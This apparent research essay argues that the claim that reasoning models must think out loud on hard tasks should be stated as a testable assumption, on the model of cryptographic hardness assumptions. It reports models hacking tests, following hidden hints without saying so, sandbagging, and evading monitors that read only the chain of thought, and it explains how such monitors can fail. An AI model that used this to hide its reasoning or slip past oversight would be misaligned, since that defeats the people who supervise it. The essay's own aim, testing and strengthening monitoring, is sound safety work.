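# Stating Chain-of-Thought Necessity as a Falsifiable Assumption

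## Why some AI safety arguments rest on written reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Over many attempts, the models get better at trying different strategies and noticing their own mistakes. For a mathematics problem, the CoT might contain a first attempt, a check that fails and a second attempt. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, it might contain a plan and notes on what each command returned.

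Safety researchers became interested in a model's chain of thought (CoT) because it sometimes shows what the model is about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, collects examples. In some, models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In others, they explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. A monitor is a system, usually another model, that reads a model's CoT, its actions or both and flags suspected misbehaviour. The developer can then block the flagged action, replace it with a safer one or send it to a person for review.

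We can expect some candour in the CoT because training usually puts less pressure on it than on the model's answers. Developers reward answers for looking helpful and harmless, which pushes them to look that way whatever the reasoning behind them. The usual training of reasoning models rewards the final result and leaves the CoT alone as long as it leads to a good answer. This explains why incriminating text can appear in the CoT, but the safety arguments that rely most on CoT monitoring need the stronger claim that such text must appear.

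### How the text serves as working memory

The stronger claim comes from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. It produces each token by running through the stack once from bottom to top, which researchers call a forward pass. Each layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and all earlier ones, but no layer can send its result back down. A forward pass can therefore contain only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before, and the number of layers largely sets that limit.

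The model outputs a token after its last layer, and that token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only this way. If a piece of reasoning has more dependent steps than a single pass can hold, the model has to write an intermediate result into a token and read it back on the next pass, much as a person writes down intermediate figures during a long calculation.

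The argument depends on the number of *dependent* steps in a task rather than the total amount of work. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a parallel machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. When tracing a long computer program, each line may use values that the previous line changed, and in general nobody knows a way to skip ahead. A transformer is very good at the first kind of work but, without a CoT, limited at the second. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this argument using the mathematics of circuits, where depth measures the number of steps that must happen one after another.

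All this holds for an ordinary transformer, but engineers can also build networks that loop the computation through the same layers, or that feed the network's internal state back in at the bottom without first turning it into a token. Either change lets a model take more dependent steps that nobody can read. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the room for unwritten serial reasoning has grown slowly across models with public weights, and that feeding the internal state back in could increase it greatly. The question now extends beyond research prototypes. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited how far the model relies on it.

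### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a CoT might contain what a monitor is meant to detect. The first is necessity, meaning that the model fails at some tasks unless it writes out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models from six families graduate-level science questions with planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When the hints stated the answer outright, all eleven models followed them more often than chance would explain, frequently without mentioning them in the CoT. Other hints had to be decoded, such as by doing arithmetic, and most models followed these without mentioning them at close to the chance rate. This is roughly what we would expect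 if the models needed written reasoning to decode the hints. The researchers concede that the drop could also have another explanation, since a model may be less inclined to act on a bad hint once it has had to reason about it openly.

Dhoot and colleagues also checked which of the coded hints each model could decode without CoT. The models could use these hints without writing about them, but mostly wrote about them anyway. For every pairing of model and hint type, the model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. They suspect that the later stages of training entrench this habit, and warn that it could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor.

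That warning is why propensity can't support a safety argument on its own. A model's habit of writing out its reasoning is useful evidence when the model has no reason to hide that reasoning. But monitors exist to catch models pursuing aims their developers would stop, and a model that needs to avoid getting caught is the most likely to drop the habit and produce a harmless-looking CoT. Necessity would still hold in this case, because a model that leaves out steps it needs to write down will fail at the task, harmful or not. Korbak and colleagues accept that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a clean CoT is not strong evidence of safety.

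A model's propensity to verbalise its reasoning and its need to do so can both change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra's CoT was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and attributed much of the decline to Astra having less of both.

### Faithfulness is a separate matter

Much of the research on CoTs examines whether they are faithful, meaning whether the text gives the real reasons for the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a CoT may be unfaithful. The model may have settled on an answer first and then written a justification for it. It may need the extra computation from producing more tokens, while the words describe something else. Or the wording may carry content that an ordinary reader wouldn't see.

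In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer even when that text isn't what drove the answer. One of their tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis. They counted a CoT as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without one. Then they removed single facts about the patient and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. If it was right in, say, 50 runs out of 100 with the fact and 40 out of 100 without it, then the fact contributed to at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses.

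By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a CoT, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two senses of "necessary". The model needed the text to reach a diagnosis, but it may not have needed the text to take account of the patient's sex, which could have influenced the reasoning at some point without being written down. They expect a consideration to appear reliably in the CoT once it takes up many consecutive forward passes of its own, but their experiments don't test this hypothesis.

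A safety argument probably doesn't need the CoT to be fully faithful. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), suggests treating the CoT less as a narrative of the model's thinking and more as a scratchpad, a tool for tasks that call for memory or planning. A scratchpad can omit a lot and still reveal what the model is working on. A monitor looking for sabotage needs to detect only the sabotage, not every influence on the model. The medical result is still a reason for caution about motives, because a motive may need no more reasoning in the CoT than the patient's sex did.

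### The externalized reasoning property

Korbak and colleagues define the externalized reasoning property as two claims: for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the CoT as working memory, and humans can, "by default", understand that CoT. The first claim rests on transformer architecture, and the second on the fact that models first learn to imitate human writing and have so far mostly kept using words the way people do.

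Korbak and colleagues attach several caveats that seriously weaken any simple version of the claim. A person may not be able to read the text a model uses, because nothing in the design of a transformer stops tokens from taking on meanings that people don't share, and further training could encourage this. Even when a task requires written reasoning, only some of the reasoning has to appear. The model might write down the laborious, harmless steps while the incriminating ones stay in its internal computation. The worst harms also may not require hard reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many severe risks likely do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But people are giving AI systems more and more high-stakes work, and a system that already has the necessary access may be able to do great damage with one short action.

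They add that the property may not hold for future models. As models become able to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will be difficult enough to require written reasoning.

### Schulz's two-part safety case

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument that its AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. In the simplest kind, an inability case, the developer argues that the system can't do the harmful thing. This becomes harder to argue as models improve. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers of a model like that can't rely on inability alone to argue that it won't carry out cyberattacks.

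Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes to rescue part of the inability argument by splitting the problem in two:

- Without its CoT, the model is incapable of causing the catastrophe.
- If the model can cause the catastrophe with its CoT, a monitor will detect the reasoning that makes it possible.

Schulz's worked example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. Testers would give the model the same tasks they normally use to measure this danger, but prevent it from writing any intermediate reasoning, including in its reply to the user, and try to get its best performance under that restriction. If the model fails because it lacks the ability, a successful escape has to involve the CoT, where the monitor is supposed to catch the attempt.

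One advantage of the case is that it doesn't require a faithful CoT. The argument holds even if the model pads the text with irrelevant remarks or thinks silently about harmless matters. Schulz adds that if a model could cause some other catastrophe without reasoning that a monitor could read, that route needs its own safety case.

The argument is weakest where the claim about necessity connects to the claim about monitoring. Failure without a CoT shows that the model can't do the whole task silently, but not that the part it has to write down will look like part of an escape. A plan might require long written reasoning about ordinary network administration and only a brief unwritten thought about its purpose. The monitor therefore has to detect more than openly stated intentions, and even firm evidence that the model needs a CoT doesn't show that the monitor can do this.

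Developers already reason this way. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of the model evading monitors may be largely confined to harmful tasks it can complete without a CoT. How reassuring this is depends on which tasks those are, and OpenAI reports in the same document that the set of tasks Astra can do without a CoT has greatly expanded.

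### Why the claim cannot yet be tested

The idea is often shortened to the claim that models must think out loud on hard tasks. In a talk published in November 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak gave a version of this claim and defined a sufficiently difficult task as one that the agent he has in mind couldn't complete without a CoT. This is fine as an explanation for a general audience, but as a hypothesis it is circular, because it means only that models need a CoT for the tasks on which they need a CoT. If a model planned an entire cyberattack without one, someone defending the claim could answer that the task had turned out not to be sufficiently difficult.

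Avoiding this circularity requires naming the tasks in advance, and human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks those are. Dhoot and colleagues scored necessity as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a CoT minus its accuracy without one. On hints that required multiplying long numbers, most of their models depended heavily on the CoT. The difference was around 50 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but never more than 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. How hard a task is therefore depends on the model and changes with each release.

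The short form also gives no threshold. Bürger and colleagues show that one can be stated by using a cut-off of 1%, but they set it for picking a single answer from a list. A model that completes a long harmful project once in every two hundred attempts without written reasoning would fall below the same cut-off, and whether that counts as "cannot" depends on how many attempts it gets.

"Humans can understand this" doesn't specify which humans, how much time they have, or whether the model that does the reading in practice understands as much as they do. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the CoT, the final answer and the correct answer. Its verdicts on one of the models matched the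 human labels 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. A human expert with the same material agreed with the original labels moderately well. A claim about legibility therefore has to specify which monitor it is about.

The claim also needs a limit on how often the monitor may be wrong. A monitor that flags every run catches all the harmful ones but is useless, so a catch rate means little without the share of harmless runs flagged. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear what level of monitorability would be enough for safety in a given domain. Until someone sets a figure, a monitor that misses one harmful run in ten could be cited equally well for or against the claim.

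## What cryptographers ask of an assumption

Cryptographers also depend on claims that something can't be done. They design systems that must withstand an adversary, such as encryption, which keeps a message secret, and digital signatures, which show that a particular person approved a document. Such a system is secure if no adversary with realistic resources can break it. With a few exceptions, nobody knows how to prove that outright.

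*The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (Barak, 2017) points out that cryptography will need unproved assumptions for as long as no one has resolved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even a proof that the answer is no wouldn't remove the need for assumptions, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard, and cryptographers need problems that are hard on randomly generated instances.

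Cryptographers can prove that one claim follows from another. A reduction is a method for converting any successful attack on a system into a solution to some underlying problem. Suppose a signature scheme comes with a reduction from factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Then anyone who could forge signatures could also factor. The reduction shows only that the scheme is secure if factoring is hard.

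Barak credits reductions with turning cryptography from something close to alchemy into a science, because they let many systems rest on a few simple, widely studied assumptions. By his rough count, fewer than 30 of the nearly 800 pages in the field's standard textbook deal with concrete assumptions.

Those few assumptions have less support than the proofs might suggest. Barak writes that there is no strong evidence that factoring is hard. He imagines a mathematician finding a fast factoring method in 1977, soon after the invention of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Researchers might then have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible. Peter Shor later found a fast method that would run on a quantum computer. For ordinary computers, the main reason to think factoring is hard is that many people have looked for a fast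 method and failed. Such failures are evidence only if people tried seriously and would have recognized a success.

### The danger of assuming the conclusion

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) opens with a story about two cryptographers. Alice tells Bob that she has designed a scheme with very short signatures, and Bob asks what it assumes. Alice says it assumes that an adversary who has seen many messages signed with her new functions still can't produce a valid signature for another message. Bob could worry that the functions are untested, but his more basic concern is that this assumption may be no weaker than "this signature scheme is secure", which would make the proof circular.

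Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, saw this problem spreading as cryptographers proposed many new assumptions, often complicated and hard to disentangle from the systems they supported. Their governing principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction that relies on it. Factoring easily meets this principle, since mathematicians studied it long before anyone used it to protect messages. Alice's assumption fails because it is about the parts of her own scheme.

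In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a reply to two critics of the field's reliance on proofs, Goldreich (2006) argues that cryptographers should rely on simple assumptions rather than assume that the finished system is secure, because people can judge a simple assumption better than a complicated one. A system's security requirements may even contradict each other, making them impossible to meet. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Intuition suggests that such proofs can't exist for hard problems, but researchers showed that they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find it plausible that some processes are hard to reverse, so this result gives them reason to believe a claim they would otherwise have doubted.

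### Size, time and probability

Naor wanted a more quantitative way to compare assumptions than a sense of which ones are simple. He states each hardness assumption with three parameters:

- *n*, the size of the problem instance.
- *t*, the most computing time the adversary may use.
- *ε*, the highest probability of success that the assumption allows.

The assumption is that, on instances of size *n*, no adversary running for at most time *t* succeeds with probability greater than *ε*. The statement must also specify how to generate the instances, because the probability is over both the random choice of instance and any random choices the adversary makes. Both *t* and *ε* can vary with *n*, so a designer can choose larger instances to get more security.

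For factoring, pick two primes *p* and *q*, each *n* bits long, and multiply them to get *N*, choosing so that every such product is equally likely. The (*n*, *t*, *ε*) factoring assumption is that no algorithm *A* with running time at most *t* satisfies

$$\Pr[A(N) = (p, q) \text{ where } p \cdot q = N] > \varepsilon.$$

This settles in advance what would refute the assumption. If *ε* is one in a million, an algorithm that factors two in every million of these numbers within time *t* refutes it, even though the algorithm nearly always fails. Factoring one unusually easy number doesn't refute it, and neither does an algorithm that needs more time than *t*.

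Naor treats the choice between concrete numbers and general growth rates as a matter of style, but for anyone building a system, the numbers matter more. Goldreich (2013), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, a note for a panel discussion, observes that a practical assumption goes well beyond the theoretical one because it fixes the instance size and refers to particular computing resources and their cost at a particular time. It can become false when computers get cheaper, even without any new mathematics.

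These figures don't help if the definition of success is wrong. For a signature scheme, cryptographers specify what access the adversary has (it may request signatures on messages of its choice) and what counts as a break (a valid signature on even one message that the signer didn't sign). Goldreich's 2006 essay describes less careful definitions. Some texts defined encryption as secure if an adversary couldn't recover the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Researchers proved that schemes satisfied inadequate definitions like this, and others later broke the schemes, which Goldreich blames on the definitions rather than the proofs.

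In the same essay, Goldreich thinks the only assumptions a designer can justify about an adversary concern its computing ability. Assumptions about its strategy are unsafe because the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will probably try something the designer didn't foresee. Naor's form is consistent with this because *t* limits how long the adversary may compute, but not how it approaches the task.

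### Challenge, verifier and falsifier

An assumption can be precise and still be very hard to refute, so Naor asks how someone would show that it was false. His preferred method is a challenge, a published problem instance that people could solve if the assumption were false. The RSA factoring challenges, a published list of numbers to factor, worked this way. The falsifier is the person or program that tries to solve the challenge, and the verifier is the procedure that checks a proposed solution.

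Naor wants challenges that are short and easy to generate, with solutions that are easy to check, ideally by anyone. Sometimes the verifier needs a secret, as when testing a pseudorandom generator. This is a program that stretches a short random input into a long string that looks random. The challenge can be a list of string pairs, each with one truly random string and one produced by the generator. The falsifier has to tell them apart noticeably more often than chance, and the verifier has to keep the right answers hidden. Naor likes this less because it requires a trusted party who won't leak the answers.

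A falsifier resembles an adversary, but it works on a fixed challenge that the designer has published, whereas an adversary may interact with a system, for example by requesting signatures. A falsifier also needs a higher success rate. An adversary refutes the assumption by succeeding slightly more often than *ε*, which may be tiny. If the assumption is false, a falsifier should succeed with probability close to 1, because people won't spend months on a challenge that they would probably fail even then. Naor writes this probability as 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is the chance that the challenge fails to expose a false assumption.

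If the assumption is false, there must be a falsifier that solves the challenge with probability at least 1 − *δ*, in time comparable to what the adversary needs. Otherwise, a false assumption could go unrefuted indefinitely. Any method of solving the challenge must also be convertible into an attack on the assumption, because otherwise someone could exploit a quirk in the challenge's design to solve it without refuting the assumption.

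### Three classes of assumption

Naor sorts assumptions mainly by how much work it takes to verify a refutation. The best class is the efficiently falsifiable assumptions, for which the work of generating a challenge and checking its solution grows only with *n* and the logarithms of 1/*ε* and 1/*δ*. If *ε* is 1 in 2⁴⁰, for example, 1/*ε* is about a trillion, but its base-2 logarithm is only 40.

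Factoring belongs in this class, although publishing a single random *N* as the challenge doesn't work. Suppose a fraction 2*ε* of all such numbers are easy to factor. The assumption is then false, because an adversary can succeed with probability greater than *ε*. But the published number is almost certainly hard to factor, so the challenge would go unsolved. Publishing enough numbers to include an easy one would make the challenge enormous.

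Naor solves this by describing a large set of numbers without listing them. The designer publishes a hash function, which maps each number to a shorter string, along with one target string. A solution is any pair of *n*-bit primes whose product hashes to the target. The designer makes the target short enough that many products share it, probably including some that are easy to factor. The falsifier works backwards from the target to list the numbers that hash to it, and tries to factor each. The verifier only has to check that the two submitted numbers are *n*-bit primes and that their product hashes to the target. The designer can make *δ* as small as they like by publishing several of these puzzles and asking for a solution to any one.

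The RSA assumption is merely falsifiable, meaning that the work of generating and checking a challenge may grow with 1/*ε* itself. The assumption, which underlies the widely used RSA cryptosystem, is that given *N*, an exponent *e* and a number *s*, it is hard to find a number *a* for which *a*ᵉ leaves remainder *s* when divided by *N*. A designer can test this by publishing about 1/*ε* different pairs of *N* and *e* with a single *s*, and accepting a solution for any pair. If *ε* is 1 in 2⁴⁰, the list has about a trillion pairs.

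The hashing trick doesn't seem to help with the RSA problem. A number's factorization shows whether it is a product of two primes of the right size, so the verifier can discard unsuitable numbers from the set. An answer to an RSA problem doesn't show whether *N* had the proper form, so the designer has to generate each *N* individually and write it down.

Naor illustrates the weakest class, the somewhat falsifiable assumptions, with a variant called Difference RSA. The adversary must find two numbers whose *e*-th powers differ by a given amount, again counting only remainders after division by *N*. Before answering, it may request many examples of such pairs, choosing the first number in each. No fixed document could contain all the examples it might request, so instead of publishing a challenge, the verifier runs the falsifier's program about 1/*ε* times. For each run, the verifier generates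 a new *N* from primes it knows, so it can answer the program's requests. If any run produces a new pair, the verifier concludes that the assumption is false.

This test is much less convenient because the verifier has to run a stranger's program for however long it takes, and Naor would use it only as a last resort. Even so, most direct claims that a system is secure are no easier to refute. As far as Naor knew, the claim that a signature scheme resists forgery was only somewhat falsifiable, because the forger may choose which messages to see signed. The same was true of the claim that a block cipher, a common encryption tool, is secure.

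That gives Bob a way to judge Alice's proof. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it takes a claim that seems not to be efficiently falsifiable and bases it on an assumption that is. A signature scheme based on factoring meets this standard, but Alice's doesn't, because her assumption is about as hard to test as the security claim itself. Naor adds that his classes reflect what cryptographers know how to do. Someone may find a better challenge and move an assumption to a higher class, but Naor has no method for proving that an assumption must stay in its current class.

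### An assumption that fits no class

Naor also describes an assumption that falls outside all three classes. It concerns powers of a number *g*, again keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Computing *g*ᶻ from *z* is easy, but recovering *z* from *g*ᶻ, known as the discrete logarithm problem, appears to be hard.

An adversary receives *g* and *h*, where *h* is *g* raised to a secret power. It must output two numbers, *g*ᶻ and *h*ᶻ, with the same exponent *z*. The obvious way is to choose *z* and then compute both powers. For instance, modulo 23 with *g* = 2 and *h* = 8, choosing *z* = 5 gives the pair 9 and 16. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is that no other way is feasible, so any program that outputs such a pair must "know" *z*.

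Cryptographers define what it means for a program to know something by using a second program, called an extractor. The assumption is that every program producing these pairs has an extractor with the same time limit that produces essentially the same pairs together with *z*.

Suppose a falsifier submits a program that outputs correct pairs, and claims that *z* appears nowhere in its workings. The verifier can check the pairs but can't confirm that no extractor exists, since there may be one that nobody has thought of. The factoring assumption is that no program succeeds, so one successful program refutes it. Here the falsifier would also have to rule out every possible extractor, which no challenge or run of a program can do.

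A mathematical proof can sometimes refute an assumption of this kind. Bellare and Palacio, in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (2004), refuted KEA2, a close relative of this assumption. In KEA2 the adversary receives *g*, *A* = *g*ᵃ, *B* = *g*ᵇ and *X* = *g*ᵃᵇ, and must output some *C* along with *C*ᵇ. The two obvious ways to do this are to choose *c* and output either *g*ᶜ and *B*ᶜ, or *A*ᶜ and *X*ᶜ. The assumption was that these are the only ways, so an extractor could always recover *c*.

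Bellare and Palacio noticed that an adversary can combine the two by outputting *C* = *gA* and the product *BX*, which equals *C*ᵇ. An extractor for this adversary would have to return a *c* for which either *g*ᶜ or *A*ᶜ equals *gA*. In the first case *a* is *c* − 1, and in the second it is the inverse of *c* − 1. Either way, *a* can be computed from *c*, which solves a discrete logarithm problem. If discrete logarithms are hard to compute, no such extractor exists and KEA2 is false.

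The flaw was simple, and Bellare and Palacio were surprised that nobody had noted it before. Other researchers had already based a result on KEA2, and Bellare and Palacio had to re-establish that result under a modified assumption. They found no weakness in the original knowledge-of-exponent assumption.

### Falsifiability as a game

Later cryptographers adopted a looser definition than Naor's. Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game between an adversary and a challenger, where the challenger is an efficient program that can decide whether the adversary has won. The game may have many rounds. Difference RSA therefore qualifies, since a challenger that has the primes can answer every request and check the final pair. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption still doesn't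 qualify, at least as it stands, because the challenger cannot decide whether an extractor exists.

A game also needs a threshold for success. In *Unprovable Security of Perfect NIZK and Non-interactive Non-malleable Commitments* (2013), Pass defines this as a probability of winning that the adversary must exceed by more than a negligible amount. The threshold is 0 for factoring, because a blind guess almost never succeeds, and 1/2 for a game in which the adversary must distinguish two things, because a random guess wins half the time. Pass also classifies games by the number of rounds and by how much computation the challenger needs. Some games would require an exponential-time challenger, so assumptions based on them fall outside Gentry and Wichs's definition.

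Requiring falsifiable assumptions rules out some security proofs. Gentry and Wichs studied succinct non-interactive arguments, which are single short messages that convince a reader of a claim whose full evidence might be very long. They showed that no black-box reduction, meaning one that uses an attacker without looking inside it, can prove these arguments secure from any falsifiable assumption. A proof therefore needs another kind of reduction or an assumption that is harder to test. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) extends the result to further arguments of this type.

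### When nobody has refuted the assumption

Naor concedes that his classes leave out a major reason for trusting an assumption: the history of attempts to break it. A problem invented last week could be in the same class as factoring. A good challenge at least allows that history to accumulate. He also notes that the verifier doesn't measure how long the falsifier took. Someone with far more computing power than the designer expected could solve the challenge by brute force. The formal assumption would not be refuted, since the attack took longer than *t*, but the designer would have been wrong to think that no attacker could run one that long.

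Cryptographers often analyse a design in an idealised model, for instance by treating a hash function as perfectly random. In a 2013 note, Goldreich warns that this can be another source of false confidence and regards it as no more than a sanity check. A design that fails in the ideal model is certainly bad, but passing rules out only that failure. He also wants theorists to name the assumption whenever they state a result, writing "we have a secure scheme, assuming A" rather than "we have a secure scheme".

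Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, questions whether the public would find out if an assumption were refuted. Cryptographers keep several assumptions in reserve so that they can switch if one fails. That plan works only if whoever breaks an assumption announces it, or if news of the break helps others find the method. An attacker may prefer to keep a solution secret, so a challenge with no published solution may already have been solved.

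An attacker could also cast doubt on an assumption she hasn't broken. Wikström imagines that Jenny has found a fast way to factor. She uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince everyone that she has broken either factoring or a separate problem about lattices (regular grids of points), without revealing which. People now have reason to doubt signatures that rely on the lattice problem, though she has made no progress on it. If she proved instead that she had broken at least one of four assumptions, and people had given each a 1% chance of being broken, that chance would rise to at least 25% for each.

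This matters because some systems work only if the assumption is both true and believed. A signature on a contract is useful only if others will hold the signer to it. If they suspect that someone could have forged it, the signer can disown the contract even though the scheme is mathematically sound. The usual security proof doesn't account for what other people believe.

Wikström doesn't take this as an argument against security proofs, and thinks that adding trust to the mathematics would mostly clutter it. He recommends choosing assumptions more carefully and using combiners more often. A combiner builds one system out of several components and keeps it secure as long as enough of them are secure. Combiners work best when their components rest on unrelated assumptions. Wikström doesn't count factoring and discrete logarithms as independent, for example, because they are too closely related.

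## Writing the assumption so that it can be tested

A hardness assumption in Naor's form specifies the problem instances, the adversary's resources and the success rate that would refute it, but the externalized reasoning property specifies none of these. The property also combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, so the first step is to separate them.

### Three clauses

A safety argument based on CoT monitoring needs three things to be true:

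- Necessity clause: the model fails the chosen tasks when it cannot write a CoT.
- Legibility clause: when the model succeeds by using its CoT, a named monitor can tell what it is doing.
- Coverage clause: the harms of concern require tasks of the chosen class and difficulty.

If all three hold, a model can't cause the harm without doing one of the chosen tasks, can't do the task without writing, and can't write what it needs without the monitor recognizing it. Schulz's safety case contains versions of necessity and legibility. Coverage is the further claim that no easier route to the harm exists. Any of the clauses can fail while the other two hold.

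Necessity failed in one of OpenAI's tests. The company instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy storage system, and told it that a monitor was reading only its CoT. Some of the successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no CoT. Legibility could still be true of this model, because it concerns only runs in which the model uses its CoT. Coverage could also be true if the harm in question requires an attack of this kind.

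A CoT can be provably necessary and still be illegible. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a shallow circuit, meaning one whose number of dependent steps doesn't grow with the input. It proves that if you replace a model's CoT with something unrelated to its content, accuracy falls to what a shallow circuit could achieve. The proof also holds if the CoT is in a private code that nobody else can read. Erasing the CoTs of open-weight models solving competition mathematics lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows that the models relied on the text, but not that a monitor could understand it.

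Coverage can fail when a harm takes little work. A coding agent with administrator access could delete a company's only backups with one command, even if it needs a CoT for every day-long project and the monitor can follow all of it. Difficulty also depends on how much help the agent has. OpenAI ran some sabotage tests in two versions, one with step-by-step instructions and one in which the agent had to find its own method. An agent that comes across instructions may need very little reasoning for a task that would otherwise take a lot.

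### The model and the tasks

The claim that language models cannot do hard tasks without a CoT covers systems that differ greatly in how much they can work out between readable tokens. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* measures this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest series of dependent steps that doesn't pass through the kind of text the model learned from human material. For a model with an ordinary CoT, the depth of a session equals the depth of one forward pass. For a looped model, it is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. If an agent stores memories as internal states instead of text, the longest chain of such memories determines the depth. The assumption therefore has to name the architecture and the system around the model, including its memory and any channels to other agents.

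Developers can calculate this depth before they train a model, which makes it easy to include in an assumption. But by design, the measure does not account for ordinary post-training, so a model keeps the same depth even if post-training makes its CoT unreadable. The assumption therefore also needs to specify a particular trained version of the model.

The assumption should also specify the task distribution, meaning the set of tasks and how often each one comes up. He and colleagues explain that naming a task isn't enough, because theorists may call it serial when no shallow circuit solves *every* instance, even though a shallow circuit might solve nearly all of them. A model could then score close to 100% without a CoT. The useful property is average-case seriality, where every shallow circuit fails on at least a fixed share of the instances once they are long enough.

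Their main example amounts to combining a random sequence of rotations, each chosen from the 60 that leave a regular 20-sided die looking the same. On long sequences, no shallow circuit does better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved sequences of every length tested, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased it. If almost every rotation were by zero degrees, however, a model could ignore those and the task would be easy. If an assumption doesn't specify the distribution of sequences, its defenders can cite the hard ones while its critics cite the easy ones.

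The difficulty threshold, *h*, is the human working time above which the assumption applies. Theory doesn't currently give a usable value. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that guarantees failure without a CoT on sufficiently long inputs. The required length depends on the number of layers, the number and width of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that look up earlier tokens), and the numerical precision. For a single layer with 32 heads of width 128 at 16-bit precision, the formula gives about 10⁷⁷ tokens. A second layer raises this to about 10¹²³³, and real models have dozens of layers. Testers therefore have to measure *h*, because the claim becomes circular again if *h* is left unspecified.

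### Success without a CoT

The assumption should list what the agent may write during the test. Testers can require a model to answer a mathematics question with only a number, but a coding agent has to write commands and code. It could use either to store intermediate reasoning, which would make its silent ability look greater than it is. Schulz also warns of the opposite error, failing to bring out everything the model can do silently. Some models, for instance, perform better when they can produce meaningless filler tokens, which give them room for more parallel computation. A reasonable rule for a coding agent allows commands and the requested code, but no reasoning, notes or explanatory comments.

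The parameter *s* is the highest success rate an agent can have without a CoT and still count as failing. Its value determines whether one lucky run in a thousand refutes the claim. But *s* limits only the success rate per attempt. If *s* is 10%, an agent that makes seven independent attempts could have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A safety argument that uses the assumption must therefore also limit the number of attempts or show that someone would notice the failed ones.

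### The monitor and its errors

The assumption needs to describe the monitor, *M*, as exactly as the model. OpenAI tested Astra against monitors that read only the CoT, only the actions and their results, or the full record. In sabotage tests based on its own codebase, Astra was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at evading a monitor that read only the CoT. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor designed for the test that read the full record.

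What the monitor looks for also matters. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing software work, choosing problems that Astra needed a CoT to solve. A full-record monitor told to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. By contrast, the first stage of OpenAI's general monitoring system caught almost none of the runs in which a model deliberately did badly on a multiple-choice test. The two tests differ in more than the monitor's instructions, but "the monitor detects it" is too vague, because if *M* is left open, a defender can answer every miss by proposing a better monitor.

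The false positive rate, *φ*, is the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, and it needs a limit so that a monitor can't pass by flagging everything. At 100,000 harmless runs a day, a *φ* of 1% means 1,000 false alarms a day. Korbak and colleagues note that a high rate can be acceptable where responding to a flag takes little effort, for example if the developer can have the model try again.

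The assumption must also specify which harmless runs are used to measure *φ*. In one coding test, OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's runs because the CoT described temporary hacks that Sol later removed. Testers who measured *φ* only on runs without such hacks would have found a lower rate.

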